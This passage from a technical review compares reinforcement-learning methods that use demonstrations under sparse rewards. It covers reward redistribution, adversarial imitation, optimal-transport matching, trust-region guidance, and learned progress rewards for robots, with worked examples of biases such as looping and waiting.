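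Patil and colleagues compared Align-RUDDER with ordinary Q-learning, the LSTM version of RUDDER, and two methods for learning from demonstrations, SQIL and DQfD, the second of which keeps training on the demonstrations. Every learner started with Q-values cloned from the demonstrations. They measured how many episodes each learner needed to reach 80% of the demonstrations' average return, over 100 trials. With 2, 5 or 10 demonstrations, Align-RUDDER was significantly faster than all four alternatives on both grids, with every p-value below 10⁻⁷.

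With 50 or 100 demonstrations, the method was no longer significantly faster than cloning followed by Q-learning. Against DQfD, the p-value was 1.0 in all four of these comparisons. Four such values would be unlikely in a two-sided test, so the test was probably one-sided and DQfD probably faster.

A smaller test with ten runs per setting shows how suddenly the task becomes easy. On the four-room grid, Align-RUDDER needed the following number of episodes:

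| Demonstrations | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 985 |
| 5 | 1,417 |
| 10 | 1,372 |
| 50 | 19 |
| 100 | 14 |

The portal probably explains the drop. If all 20 entrances are equally likely, ten demonstrations miss about 60% of them on average, while fifty miss 8%. Q-values cloned from fifty demonstrations therefore already cover almost every situation. A learner with ten or fewer has to find its own way to unfamiliar entrances, and a reward for arriving in the second room is useful whichever entrance it used.

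These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the redistributed reward. Align-RUDDER estimated its Q-values directly from the redistributed rewards, whereas the other learners, including the LSTM version, used Q-learning, so some of its advantage may come from the update rule. Patil and colleagues also didn't test a shaping potential built from the same demonstrations, such as the similarity potential of Brys and colleagues, so the results don't show whether alignment makes better use of ten demonstrations than simpler shaping does.

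### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better pickaxe, use that to mine iron for a third, and then dig deep underground. Patil and colleagues gave a reward only for the diamond, although the competition that supplied their data also offered rewards for intermediate items.

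Clustering the changes in the image and the player's inventory gave 19 events, all inventory changes such as collecting a log. The ten shortest demonstrations that reached a diamond were aligned, and every position with a high redistributed reward became a sub-goal, which split the task into 31 sub-tasks. A separate sub-agent for each sub-task first imitated the corresponding parts of the demonstrations and then trained in the game with PPO. A main agent ran the sub-agents in the order given by the alignment but could deviate from it.

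The system mined a diamond in 0.1% of runs. Mining one takes 31 sub-tasks in a row, so even this low rate requires an average success rate of about 80% on each. ForgER++, an earlier system that found its sub-goals with a hand-written rule, succeeded in 0.067% of runs and was not held to the competition's limit of 8 million steps.

Patil and colleagues describe this as learning from "only ten demonstrations", but that number applies only to the alignment. They explain in the appendix that the sub-agents imitated segments from all the available demonstrations, which covered diamond runs and two easier tasks, chopping trees and making an iron pickaxe. According to the paper, the dataset had 117 demonstrations, 67 of which reached a diamond. Ten demonstrations were therefore enough to identify the sub-goals and their order, but the experiment doesn't show that ten are enough to learn how to achieve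 them.

To help the sub-agents explore, Patil and colleagues also saved successful runs and replayed them to start later sub-agents part-way through the game, since practising a late sub-task normally requires completing all the earlier ones. Each sub-agent received its reward for reaching its own sub-goal, so return equivalence does not apply to this part of the training. For example, a sub-agent could waste wood needed for a later tool without losing any of its own reward.

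### Later Minecraft agents

Later systems found diamonds more often, with rewards that people had specified for intermediate steps. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used no demonstrations. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns to predict the consequences of its actions and practises on those predictions. In each episode, it received 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond, and gained or lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it gained or lost. It found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs.

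The rewards for the 12 items give the learner much of the information that Align-RUDDER had to extract from its demonstrations. PPO and two other standard algorithms never found a diamond with the same rewards, so these were not sufficient by themselves. DreamerV3 also played a version of the game in which blocks break faster than normal.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned entirely from recordings and never practised in the real game. Its rewards came from event logs in the data, which marked success on 20 tasks. During testing, it followed a fixed list of prompts specifying which task to attempt next, and it played through ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Training inside the learned model improved on imitation alone, with the largest gains on the items hardest to obtain.

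| System | Human recordings | Rewards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-RUDDER | Ten for the alignment, many more for the sub-agents | Diamond only, redistributed to learned sub-goals | 0.1% of runs |
| DreamerV3 | None | 12 items, plus small health terms | 0.4% of episodes at the end of training |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | Success on each of 20 tasks | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

The methods differ too much in controls, time limits and training budgets to be ranked by these rates. The rates show, however, that an agent can reach a diamond without demonstrations if someone lists the steps in advance. Alignment is more useful when recordings exist but nobody has written such a list.

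### When alignment fails

Alignment works best with about 20 types of event or fewer. With many more, two demonstrations share few events, and a good alignment is hard to distinguish from a random one. Coarser clustering reduces the number of types but may merge events that should be separate. On the four-room grid with ten demonstrations, allowing at most eight clusters gave the same result as allowing 15, but allowing only five raised the number of episodes from 1,372 to 7,892.

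The demonstrations also need to share a strategy. If half of them use the key and the other half climb through the window, there may be no common sequence. The tree that ClustalW builds can separate the two groups so that each gets its own alignment, but each alignment then has fewer demonstrations. If no shared events remain, the final correction gives the whole reward at the end, so the learner faces the original sparse reward.

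The redistributed reward also causes a less obvious problem for temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning, because the same step can earn different amounts depending on what happened earlier. Suppose two routes lead to the same room, from which success is certain. The demonstrated route fails 10% of the time, and otherwise includes an event worth 0.4 just before the room. The other route never fails but contains no recorded event. Over whole episodes, the demonstrated route earns 0.9 on average and the other earns 1.

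Q-learning, however, stores a single value for the room. A learner that arrives by the demonstrated route has 0.6 left to collect, and one that arrives by the safe route has 1, so the estimate falls between 0.6 and 1. If it is 0.8, the demonstrated route appears to be worth 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.8) = 1.08 and the safe route only 0.8. The learner therefore chooses the riskier route, as it would for any estimate in that range.

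Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the redistributed reward may depend on history, but say that a poor alignment can only slow learning because the best policy stays the same. In this example the best policy stays the same, but Q-learning converges to a different one. A Monte Carlo learner would choose correctly because it adds up the rewards of whole episodes. Including the running alignment score in the state would also solve the problem, since the room would then have a separate value for each route.

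### Step rewards from unsuccessful episodes

Align-RUDDER needs successful demonstrations, but ARES, introduced in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025), can also use poor or even random episodes if their final returns are recorded. ARES trains a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the return from all the steps of an episode. The network's attention weights control how strongly each step influences that prediction. To compute the reward for one step, ARES sets the final prediction's weights for all the other steps to zero and takes the network's output. During training, the learner receives the reward stored for the most similar recorded state-action pair.

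Holmes and Chi tested ARES on three simple tasks and on five simulated bodies, such as a hopper and a swimmer, using two learning algorithms for each body. They withheld all rewards until the end of the episode. One set of data came from an agent that was still learning, so most of its episodes were poor. The datasets for the simple tasks had between 99 and 499 episodes, of which only one was optimal for two of the tasks and five for the third. The datasets for the simulated bodies had at least a million recorded steps each. With these data, ARES came fairly close to learning with immediate rewards in 10 of the 13 combinations of task and algorithm.

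The other set of data came from random behaviour and was much smaller, with 1,000 to 20,000 steps for each simulated body. On this data, ARES beat learning from the delayed reward in seven combinations, did about as well in four and worse in two. These results may not carry over to tasks with a simple reward for success. The withheld returns were sums of many small rewards, so even random episodes had different returns. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, random attempts at a hard task nearly all return 0, and the transformer has almost no differences to learn from.

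ARES also does not preserve return equivalence. Its step rewards don't have to add up to the true return, and the learner trains on them instead of the task reward. Holmes and Chi say that the method has no theoretical guarantee and that its justification is practical. They illustrate the risk with a grid where the learner must walk around a cliff, modified to give a reward of 100 at the goal. If a shaping method wrongly assigns a positive reward to another square, the learner can keep returning to that square forever, and they found that LSTM-based methods had this problem. A final correction like the one in Align-RUDDER would take back the extra reward at the end of the episode, but the task would also need a time limit to end the episode when the learner is stuck in a loop.

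## Simulation experiments that reward resemblance to the demonstrator

Many control tasks have no distinct events to align. A walking robot, for example, produces a continuous stream of joint angles and velocities. Resemblance rewards can handle these tasks because they compare the learner's time steps directly with the demonstrator's.

### A discriminator as a source of reward

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, gets its score from a discriminator. Wu and colleagues trained theirs against a network that imitates the recordings, but in GAIL the learner itself takes that network's place. The discriminator sees state-action pairs from the demonstrations and from the learner's recent episodes, and outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. The learner receives

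r_D(s, a) = −log[1 − D(s, a)].

Training alternates between updating the learner's policy to earn more of this reward and retraining the discriminator on the new episodes.

With equal amounts of data from the demonstrator and the learner, the ideal D for a pair is its share of the demonstrator's steps divided by the sum of its shares of the demonstrator's and the learner's steps. Suppose a pair makes up 2% of the demonstrator's steps. If it makes up 0.5% of the learner's steps, D is 0.8 and the reward is 1.61. If it also makes up 2% of the learner's, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69, and at 8% the reward falls to 0.22. The reward is zero for a pair the demonstrator never produced. The reward therefore pushes the learner towards the demonstrator's overall mix of steps.

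*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can work with as few as 200 recorded steps from four trajectories but may need 25 million steps of interaction with the environment. The paper's version of GAIL reuses stored experience and needs about a tenth as much interaction on average.

GAIL ignores the task reward. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, combined the two in a method called POfD, which trains the learner on

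r(s, a) + λ r_D(s, a),

where r is the task reward and λ sets the weight of resemblance. Before the first success, r is zero everywhere, so the learner follows the resemblance reward and explores near the recorded trajectories. After that, both terms affect what it learns.

The right weight λ for the resemblance reward depends on the length of the task. A perfect imitator earns 0.69λ per step, or 69λ over 100 steps without discounting. If success gives a single reward of 1, the resemblance reward over those 100 steps exceeds it for any λ above about 0.014.

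### Matching steps by distance

The discriminator changes throughout training, which can make learning unstable. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed measure of distance instead. Its method, PWIL, is based on *optimal transport*, which pairs the learner's steps with the demonstrator's to minimize the total distance between paired steps.

The best pairing is known only when the episode ends, so to give a reward at every step, PWIL pairs each new step with the nearest unused demonstrated step. If the episode and the demonstration have the same length, each demonstrated step can be used once.

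Suppose the state is a position on a line, the demonstration visits 1, 2 and 3, and each step earns a reward of e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the demonstration state it is paired with. The table shows three possible episodes.

| Learner's positions | Distances to partners | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0.37, 0.14 | 1.50 |
| 1, 2.6, 3 | 0, 0.4, 1 | 1, 0.67, 0.37 | 2.04 |

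In the second episode, the learner waits at 1. Its first step uses up the demonstrated step there, so its later steps are matched with more distant ones. If demonstrated steps could be reused, waiting would earn 3, as much as following the whole demonstration.

The third episode shows the drawback of pairing steps immediately. The nearest partner for 2.6 is 3, so when the learner reaches 3, only the demonstrated step at 2 remains. Pairing 2.6 with 2 and 3 with 3 would have cut the total distance from 1.4 to 0.6, but the program would have needed the learner's next position to choose those pairs.

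Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on simulated bodies without a task reward. From one demonstration, thinned to every twentieth step, a humanoid learned to run and scored over 7,000, where 5,000 corresponds to standing. PWIL's final scores were higher than Discriminator-Actor-Critic's on four of six bodies, similar on one and lower on the other, although Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned faster on three. Allowing demonstrated steps to be reused significantly reduced PWIL's performance on three bodies.

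PWIL also consistently learned to open a door with a simulated hand, using only the images from 25 human demonstrations. The episode ended as soon as the door opened, so a learner that merely prolonged the episode would have failed.

### Closeness in a latent space

Distances between camera images are often misleading, because a small object can move a long way while changing only a few pixels. In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) therefore train a network to turn each image into a short vector, called its *latent* representation. They also train it so that the current vector and the action predict the next vector, which encourages states a few steps apart to have similar vectors.

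They compared distance measures on three images of a maze, in which the true distance from the first position to the second was 0.25 times the distance from the first to the third. Comparing pixels gave a ratio of 0.98, and a network trained without the prediction requirement gave 11.8. Their measure gave 0.48, which is too high but correctly places the second position closer than the third.

If the learner's new image is close enough to a recorded one, it receives

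r + αᵏ r_e,

where r_e is the size of the bonus, k is the number of steps the demonstration still needed from that image, and α is below 1. The bonus therefore grows towards the goal, so it measures progress as well as resemblance. The threshold for "close enough" is the average distance between consecutive recorded images.

A bonus like this could reward the learner for waiting next to the goal. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by applying a penalty at every step before success and keeping the bonus no larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 1 and a bonus of at most 1, waiting never yields more than 0, while success yields 100 in their robot experiments.

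The bonus can still favour a detour. Suppose α is 0.95, the demonstration takes 20 steps, and an unrecorded route takes 10. Without discounting, the penalties before success total 7.2 on the demonstrated route and 9 on the shorter one, so the shaped reward favours the longer route. With γ = 0.99 and a success reward of 100, the discounted success reward is about 9 higher on the shorter route, which makes that route better.

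The method learned faster than three competing methods on four simulated arm tasks, with 5 to 20 demonstrations each. A further comparison shows what the bonus adds to replay, since all versions replayed the demonstrations during training. The bonus slowed learning at first, but it made the largest difference of any component on the longest task, moving a can. A real arm also learned three tasks with 5 to 10 demonstrations each, reaching 100% success in 26 minutes to two and a half hours.

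### Rewards for prolonging or ending the episode

The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so unlike with potential-based shaping, a learner that loops through the same states keeps the reward it collects. The general bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) on the loss still applies, but these rewards are too large for the bound to be useful.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has the same layout as the earlier two-state example. The demonstrator goes from A to B and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes back to A once before finishing:

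- The move from A to B makes up half of the steps for both, so D is 0.5 and the move earns 0.69.
- The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the move earns 1.10.
- The demonstrator never moves back from B to A, so that move earns 0.

With γ = 0.99, the episode with the loop earns 2.44, while going straight to the goal earns 1.78. Training the discriminator further helps little. If the learner makes n loops, the move to the goal earns log(n + 2), which is only 6.9 after 1,000 loops, and one more loop would still increase the return.

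If reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1, as in POfD, the direct route is better than the single loop only when λ is below 0.03. With a larger λ, the extra resemblance reward outweighs the loss from reaching the goal two steps later.

This *survival bias* can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so that a simulated hopper earned the same positive reward for every step until it fell. The hopper used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy cloned from demonstrations. Good results on tasks that reward staying upright are weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

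Using log D as the reward creates the opposite bias. Because log D is never positive, a learner can get a higher total reward by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. The difference log D − log(1 − D) can have either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy steps from the demonstrator's. The learner may then end the episode before it has learned to imitate the demonstrator.

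Both biases arise because the reward stops when the episode ends, which implicitly gives the final state a value of zero, as in Grześ's examples. In a task that never ended, a constant reward of 0.69 per step would be harmless because every policy would collect the same total.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic removes the jump by adding an *absorbing state* to the end of every trajectory, including the demonstrations. The learner stays there forever, and the discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for the others. The return from the last real step becomes

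r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ),

where s_a is the absorbing state. If that state earns 0.69 per step in the example, going straight to the goal is worth about 70, and shuttling between A and B forever is worth about 35.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated arm that had to reach a block or push it next to another. With 600 human demonstrations, a learner that used −log(1 − D) without an absorbing state failed completely, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

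The correction works less well when an episode can end in several ways, some of which may not complete the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so an agent that crashes can collect the reward the discriminator learned from successful demonstrations. A task reward given only for success would help distinguish success from failure. In the same paper's experiments, a version that learned only from fresh experience also needed more interaction than GAIL. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the correction turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra software around the environment.

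### A ceiling near the demonstrator's level

Correcting the end of the episode does not help when the demonstrations are poor. A learner that finds a better technique becomes easier to distinguish from the demonstrator, which lowers D and the resemblance reward. Suppose the demonstrator's technique succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 90% of the time, with 100 steps per attempt. If the better technique lowers D from 0.5 to 0.1, the learner loses 59λ in resemblance reward and gains 0.3 in task reward. The demonstrator's technique therefore yields more total reward for any λ above about 0.005. At λ = 0.005, a perfect imitator would receive only 0.0035 per step, which may be too little to guide early exploration.

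The problem can also occur with competent demonstrations of a slightly different task. In *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) recorded 40 demonstrations of a simulated arm inserting a peg into a hole shaped like the digit 0. The learner then had to insert pegs into holes shaped like the digits 1 to 4, with a reward of 1 for success. GAIL and POfD failed most of the time, which Guo and colleagues attribute to both methods training the learner to imitate a demonstrator who was doing a different task.

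Their own method estimated a value function from the demonstrations, pushed it towards zero elsewhere and used it as a potential. It had the best results on all four shapes. Its advantage over POfD can't be attributed to the potential-based form alone, because the new method also replayed the demonstrations. Compared with the same algorithm using replay alone, it did about equally well on the original task, but its advantage grew as the task moved further from the recorded one.

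### LOGO: steps towards the demonstrator

*Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2022) presents LOGO, an algorithm that leaves the task reward unchanged and updates the policy twice in each iteration.

The first update is an ordinary step of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. It uses the *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. TRPO selects the policy with the highest expected advantage under the task reward, among those whose divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

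In the second update, LOGO selects the policy closest to the demonstrator's from the *trust region*, the set of policies within a divergence of δₖ from the TRPO result. The region stays the same size for a set number of iterations, then shrinks by 5% or 10%, depending on the task, whenever the average return exceeds its average over the last ten iterations. If only recordings are available, a discriminator estimates the distance to the demonstrator, but its output is never added to the task reward.

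The analysis assumes that, early in training, the demonstrator's actions have an average advantage of at least β > 0 in every state, measured with the learner's own value estimates. The change in expected return J over one iteration is then at least

−√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)² + β/(1 − γ) − ε′√(2D_b)/(1 − γ),

where ε and ε′ are the largest advantages, in absolute size, before and after the TRPO step, and D_b is the new policy's divergence from the demonstrator's. The bound improves when the demonstrator is much better than the learner and when the learner moves closer to the demonstrator.

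The bound doesn't guarantee progress at realistic settings. With the δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 used in the experiments, its first term is −1,400ε. Its second term is at most 100ε′, since β cannot exceed ε′. The bound can therefore be positive only if the largest advantage grows at least fourteenfold in a single TRPO step.

The assumption is also hard to satisfy when rewards are sparse, because the advantage of an action depends on what the learner does next. On the ten-position lock, a correct first press followed by nine random ones succeeds once in 262,144 attempts, so the advantage of that first press is at most about four millionths. In a dead end, every action has an advantage of zero, so the assumption fails.

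Once the learner has overtaken the demonstrator, a different bound limits the loss per iteration to

(√(2δ) γε + 3R_max δₖ)/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward. The proof contains a slip. It uses δₖ, a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as if it limited the total variation distance, which can be as large as √(δₖ/2). For δₖ = 0.01 that is 0.07, so the trust region has to shrink further than the formula suggests to make the second update equally safe.

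Rengarajan and colleagues tested LOGO on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. In three of them, the agent earned rewards only after moving a certain distance, and in the fourth it received its reward at the end of the episode. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies and contained 183 to 5,000 steps. TRPO alone made little progress, and GAIL at best matched the demonstrator. POfD used the demonstrations but did not reach the best policy, while LOGO performed almost as well as a learner trained with frequent rewards.

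A further test on the hopper gives more direct evidence of the ceiling. LOGO finished close to the demonstrator's level when the trust region never shrank. In runs where shrinking began only after 500 or 1,000 iterations, performance rose as soon as the shrinking started. The demonstrations were the same in each case, so continued guidance was limiting the learner's performance.

They also trained policies for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a detailed simulator and then ran them on the real robot. The first task was to reach a point within a metre in 20 seconds, with a reward of 1 for success. The demonstrator had learned in a much cruder simulator and followed inefficient paths. LOGO tracked the points well, while the policy trained with TRPO alone often seemed to circle aimlessly.

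In the second task, the robot also had to avoid an obstacle, with a penalty of 1 for a collision. The demonstrator had no obstacle sensor and averaged −0.88, so it must have collided in at least 88% of attempts. LOGO learned to avoid the obstacle by combining the demonstrator's steering with its own sensor readings. The robot experiments compared LOGO with TRPO and the demonstrator, but not with POfD.

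### HYPO: a guide that learns from the learner

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, argue that POfD and LOGO can produce an "excessively conservative policy" once the learner outperforms the demonstrator. POfD keeps rewarding resemblance, and LOGO keeps pulling the policy towards a demonstrator that never improves, though the pull weakens over time. Removing the guidance altogether could let the policy get worse, since sparse rewards may be too uncertain to prevent it.

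The HYPO algorithm uses a separate policy as a guide. The guide starts by copying the demonstrations and gradually copies more of the learner's behaviour. The learner trains with PPO on the task reward, with a penalty for diverging from the guide. This penalty weakens over time. As the guide improves, staying close to it limits the learner's performance less.

A discriminator controls what the guide copies. Let d be its estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and let η be the assumed share of the learner's steps that are as good as the demonstrator's. The guide's training gives each demonstrated step a weight of

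α − η/[d(1 − d)],

where α is a constant, and each of the learner's steps a weight of 1/(1 − d). As η rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a demonstrated step with d = 0.5 loses 1.6 in weight. One of the learner's steps has a weight of 1.1 when d is 0.1 and 10 when d is 0.9, so the guide first copies the learner where it resembles the demonstrator. The method does not measure η. Yang and colleagues set it to increase during training, so the schedule has to be roughly right for the task.

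In the comparison, simulated bodies earned a reward of 1 only after moving a given distance. PPO learned nothing useful. GAIL reached the demonstrator's level, and POfD did better than GAIL only on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. LOGO did relatively well but learned slowly in the later stages. HYPO beat all of them by a large margin on every body and depended least on the number and quality of the demonstrations. In a football game and a drone simulation, again with demonstrations from a partly trained policy, HYPO performed nearly as well as an expert trained with frequent rewards.

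LOGO came close to the best policy in its creators' experiments but fell well short in Yang and colleagues'. The two papers used different demonstrations, learning algorithms and tuning, and in each the new method performed best. POfD's weakness is more certain than the ranking of HYPO and LOGO, because POfD fell short in both sets of experiments and in Guo and colleagues' peg-insertion test.

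## Robot experiments with learned measures of task progress

A progress reward, unlike a resemblance reward, in principle lets the robot work differently from the demonstrator, but progress is difficult to measure. An operator can easily see whether a shirt is folded at the end of an attempt, but it is much harder to judge how far the robot has got halfway through, when one side is folded over and the other is creased.

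Real robots are also slow. At 20 control steps per second, a million steps (a common amount of training in simulation) take about 14 hours of uninterrupted movement, and someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Hardware experiments are therefore limited to tens or hundreds of attempts, and most start from a policy that already succeeds occasionally.

### Time order as the label

Each frame of a successful recording can be labeled with task progress according to its position in the recording. In a recording of 200 frames, frame 50 gets the label 0.25 and frame 150 gets 0.75, and a network learns to predict the label from the image. This method assumes that the demonstrator works at a steady pace. If the demonstrator hesitates for half of the recording, the labels rise by 0.5 while nothing in the scene changes.

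Robo-Dopamine, by Tan and colleagues, reduces this problem by having human annotators mark where each sub-task ends in the training videos. Each sub-task then counts for an equal share of the progress, however long it took. A vision-language model learns to compare two moments and predict the change in progress between them. For an advance, the label is the share of the remaining distance that the robot covered, so moving from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. For a setback, it is the share of earlier progress that the robot lost, so falling from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. These fractions always keep the total between 0 and 1, whereas adding up plain differences could push it above 1 as errors accumulate.

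The system estimates progress relative to the previous moment, the start of the task and an image of the finished task, then averages the three estimates. On three real tasks, using only one estimate lowered average success from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0%. The model was first trained on about 3,400 hours of video, then adapted to each new task with a single demonstration. Without that demonstration, success was 63.2%.

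Because Robo-Dopamine uses this estimate as a potential, a robot cannot keep collecting reward by staying in a state with a falsely high score.

### High scores for states that look right

A model trained only on successes has no examples of failure. A gripper hovering over a plate looks much like the end of a successful delivery, even if the object fell on the way. Time order provides labels only for states on the demonstrated path, but the robot constantly visits nearby states while it learns.

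*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how policies exploit such scores. In simulation, the researchers trained policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave door, with Robo-Dopamine's score as the only reward. Over five runs of 300,000 steps per task, the policies learned neither task. The researchers also ranked the saved versions of the microwave policy by the reward Robo-Dopamine gave them. The top fifth had an average true success rate of 0.5%.

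The form of the reward may explain part of this result. Zhang and colleagues used the rescaled progress score itself as the reward at every step, instead of using it as a potential alongside a reward for success. A policy could collect reward by waiting in any state with an above-average score, whether or not that score was correct. The experiment also used one camera, whereas the full system uses several. The experiment therefore shows that the raw score is unsafe as an objective, but it does not test Robo-Dopamine as its creators use it.

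Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward model that divides a task into stages and normally checks that the gripper is holding the object before moving past the grasping stage. When they removed this check on two simulated tasks, with four runs each, the model advanced to the next stage too early. The robot often travelled to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

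### Withholding reward from uncertain matches

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for unreliable scores. Its model compares two five-frame clips and outputs a similarity score. It is trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data. The model is trained to give high scores to clips from the same part of a video, and low scores to clips from elsewhere or from the same part played backwards. The reversed clips train it to distinguish opening a drawer from closing it, which a single image cannot show.

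For a new task, RARM cuts one successful demonstration into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value according to its position. It compares the robot's latest clip with all of them and finds the best match. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match meets two conditions, and 0 otherwise:

- The similarity score is at most 0.5 below the highest score that the reference clip gets against clips from its own demonstration.
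- The reference clip is further along than any earlier confident match in the same attempt.

The robot can work faster or slower than the demonstrator, or pause and recover, because its clip may match any point in the recording. Repeating a movement brings no extra reward, since only a new high is rewarded. Dropping an object is not directly penalized, but the rewards stop if later clips no longer match the recording.

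This rule still favours the demonstrated route. Every advance earns 1 regardless of its size, so passing through 20 reference clips in turn earns 20, while a shortcut that skips half of them earns 10. In simulation, a success reward of 5 and a penalty of 0.5 per step work against this bias.

To test the confidence condition, Yang, Wang and colleagues took a successful and a failed attempt at folding a shirt and counted how often each model's estimate reached a new high. With RARM, the failed attempt still earned 50% as much reward as the successful one, compared with 82% to 97% for four other models. Without the confidence condition, it would have earned about 189% as much, so the condition accounts for all of RARM's advantage in this example.

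RARM had the best overall success rates on nine simulated tasks, with five runs of a million steps per task. The alternatives included RoboMeter, a vision-language progress model that learns partly from comparisons between trajectories. Every learner also received a signal for success, but none trained on that signal alone, so the results compare the reward models without showing how much any of them improves on the success signal. On the five longer tasks, training attempts also started from intermediate states of a demonstration, which by itself makes exploration easier.

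The researchers also displaced the simulated arm during attempts. After a 10 cm displacement, the RARM policies kept 83% of their usual success rate and the RoboMeter policies kept 71%. After a 20 cm displacement, both lost about half, with RARM falling from 95.6% to 48.2% and RoboMeter from 48.8% to 23.7%. RARM's advantage after the larger displacement therefore comes from its higher success rate when the arm is not displaced.

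### Scoring the movement

Dream2Reward evaluates the robot's movement rather than the state it reaches. From four recent frames and the task instruction, a network predicts a latent representation of the scene half a second later, assuming the task is going well. Let v be the predicted change in this representation and u the change that actually follows. The method compares their lengths with

m = exp(−|log(‖u‖/‖v‖)|),

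which is 1 when the lengths are equal and 0.5 when one is twice the other. The reward, limited to between −1 and 1, is

cos(u, v) · m − 0.3(1 − m).

| Movement in the latent space | cos(u, v) | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half or twice the distance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right distance, 60° off course | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right direction, a hundredth of the distance | 1 | 0.01 | −0.29 |
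| Right distance, opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A robot that stalls next to the goal loses reward, even though its progress score might stay high. Moving back and forth along a straight path earns about zero reward, but there is no proof that this holds for longer loops. The network makes only one prediction for each situation, so a robot that grasps a cup from a different but equally good side can score badly.

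Policies trained with this reward succeeded nearly every time on the two simulated door and drawer tasks. For the microwave, the top 20% of saved policies, ranked by model reward, all had a true success rate of 100%. The model learned from large collections of human and robot demonstrations, so these results don't show that a reward can be learned from a few recordings.

Zhang and colleagues also scored 400 real trajectories from four tasks, 234 successes and 166 failures. They calculated the probability that a random success has a higher average score than a random failure. It was 0.95 for Dream2Reward, 0.93 for RoboMeter and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine. Guessing would give 0.5. However, 200 of the successes were human demonstrations and all of the failures came from a learned policy, so a model could do well by recognising how a human operator moves the robot. Comparing the failures with the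 policy's own 34 successes would have been a fairer test.

Robo-Dopamine did much better in its creators' own test, where it sorted 180 real attempts at three tasks into successes, partial successes and failures with 92.8% accuracy. Averaging over whole attempts may explain some of the difference. Even if every individual score is correct, a failure that reaches 0.8 a third of the way through and stays there has an average progress of 0.67, higher than the 0.5 of a success that advances steadily.

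### Checks for unfamiliar states and synthetic failures

STDR, the stage-based method of Yang, Chen and colleagues, starts with 30 demonstration videos per task. A vision-language model divides them into K stages. One network recognises the current stage k, counting from 0, and another estimates the progress p within it. The robot receives a reward of (k + p)/K at each step, or 1 when it has succeeded.

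STDR has several safeguards besides the grasp check. A network trained to reconstruct familiar images flags those it reconstructs badly, and STDR then resets the stage estimate to 0. As images become less like the demonstrations, the progress estimate relies more on the nearest demonstrated frame, and beyond a threshold of difference the estimate drops to 0.

These safeguards matter because STDR uses the score itself as the reward at each step. If there are four stages and success ends the attempt, a robot that waits at p = 0.9 in the last stage receives 0.975 per step, and its total soon exceeds the single reward of 1 for finishing.

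STDR did better than two rewards based on similarity to a goal image on all 14 simulated tasks, with four runs each. On three tasks that required precise control, the success reward alone led to success rates of 0%, 0% and 1%, while STDR reached 96%, 94% and 63%. This is good evidence that STDR helped with exploration. A policy that imitated the same demonstrations succeeded in 6% to 13% of attempts. On the hardest of the three tasks, picking up a cube, a hand-written reward did considerably better than STDR, at 96%. On hardware, the researchers only scored recorded videos, and no robot learned from the scores. STDR gave low scores to the failures shown, while the two similarity rewards stayed high.

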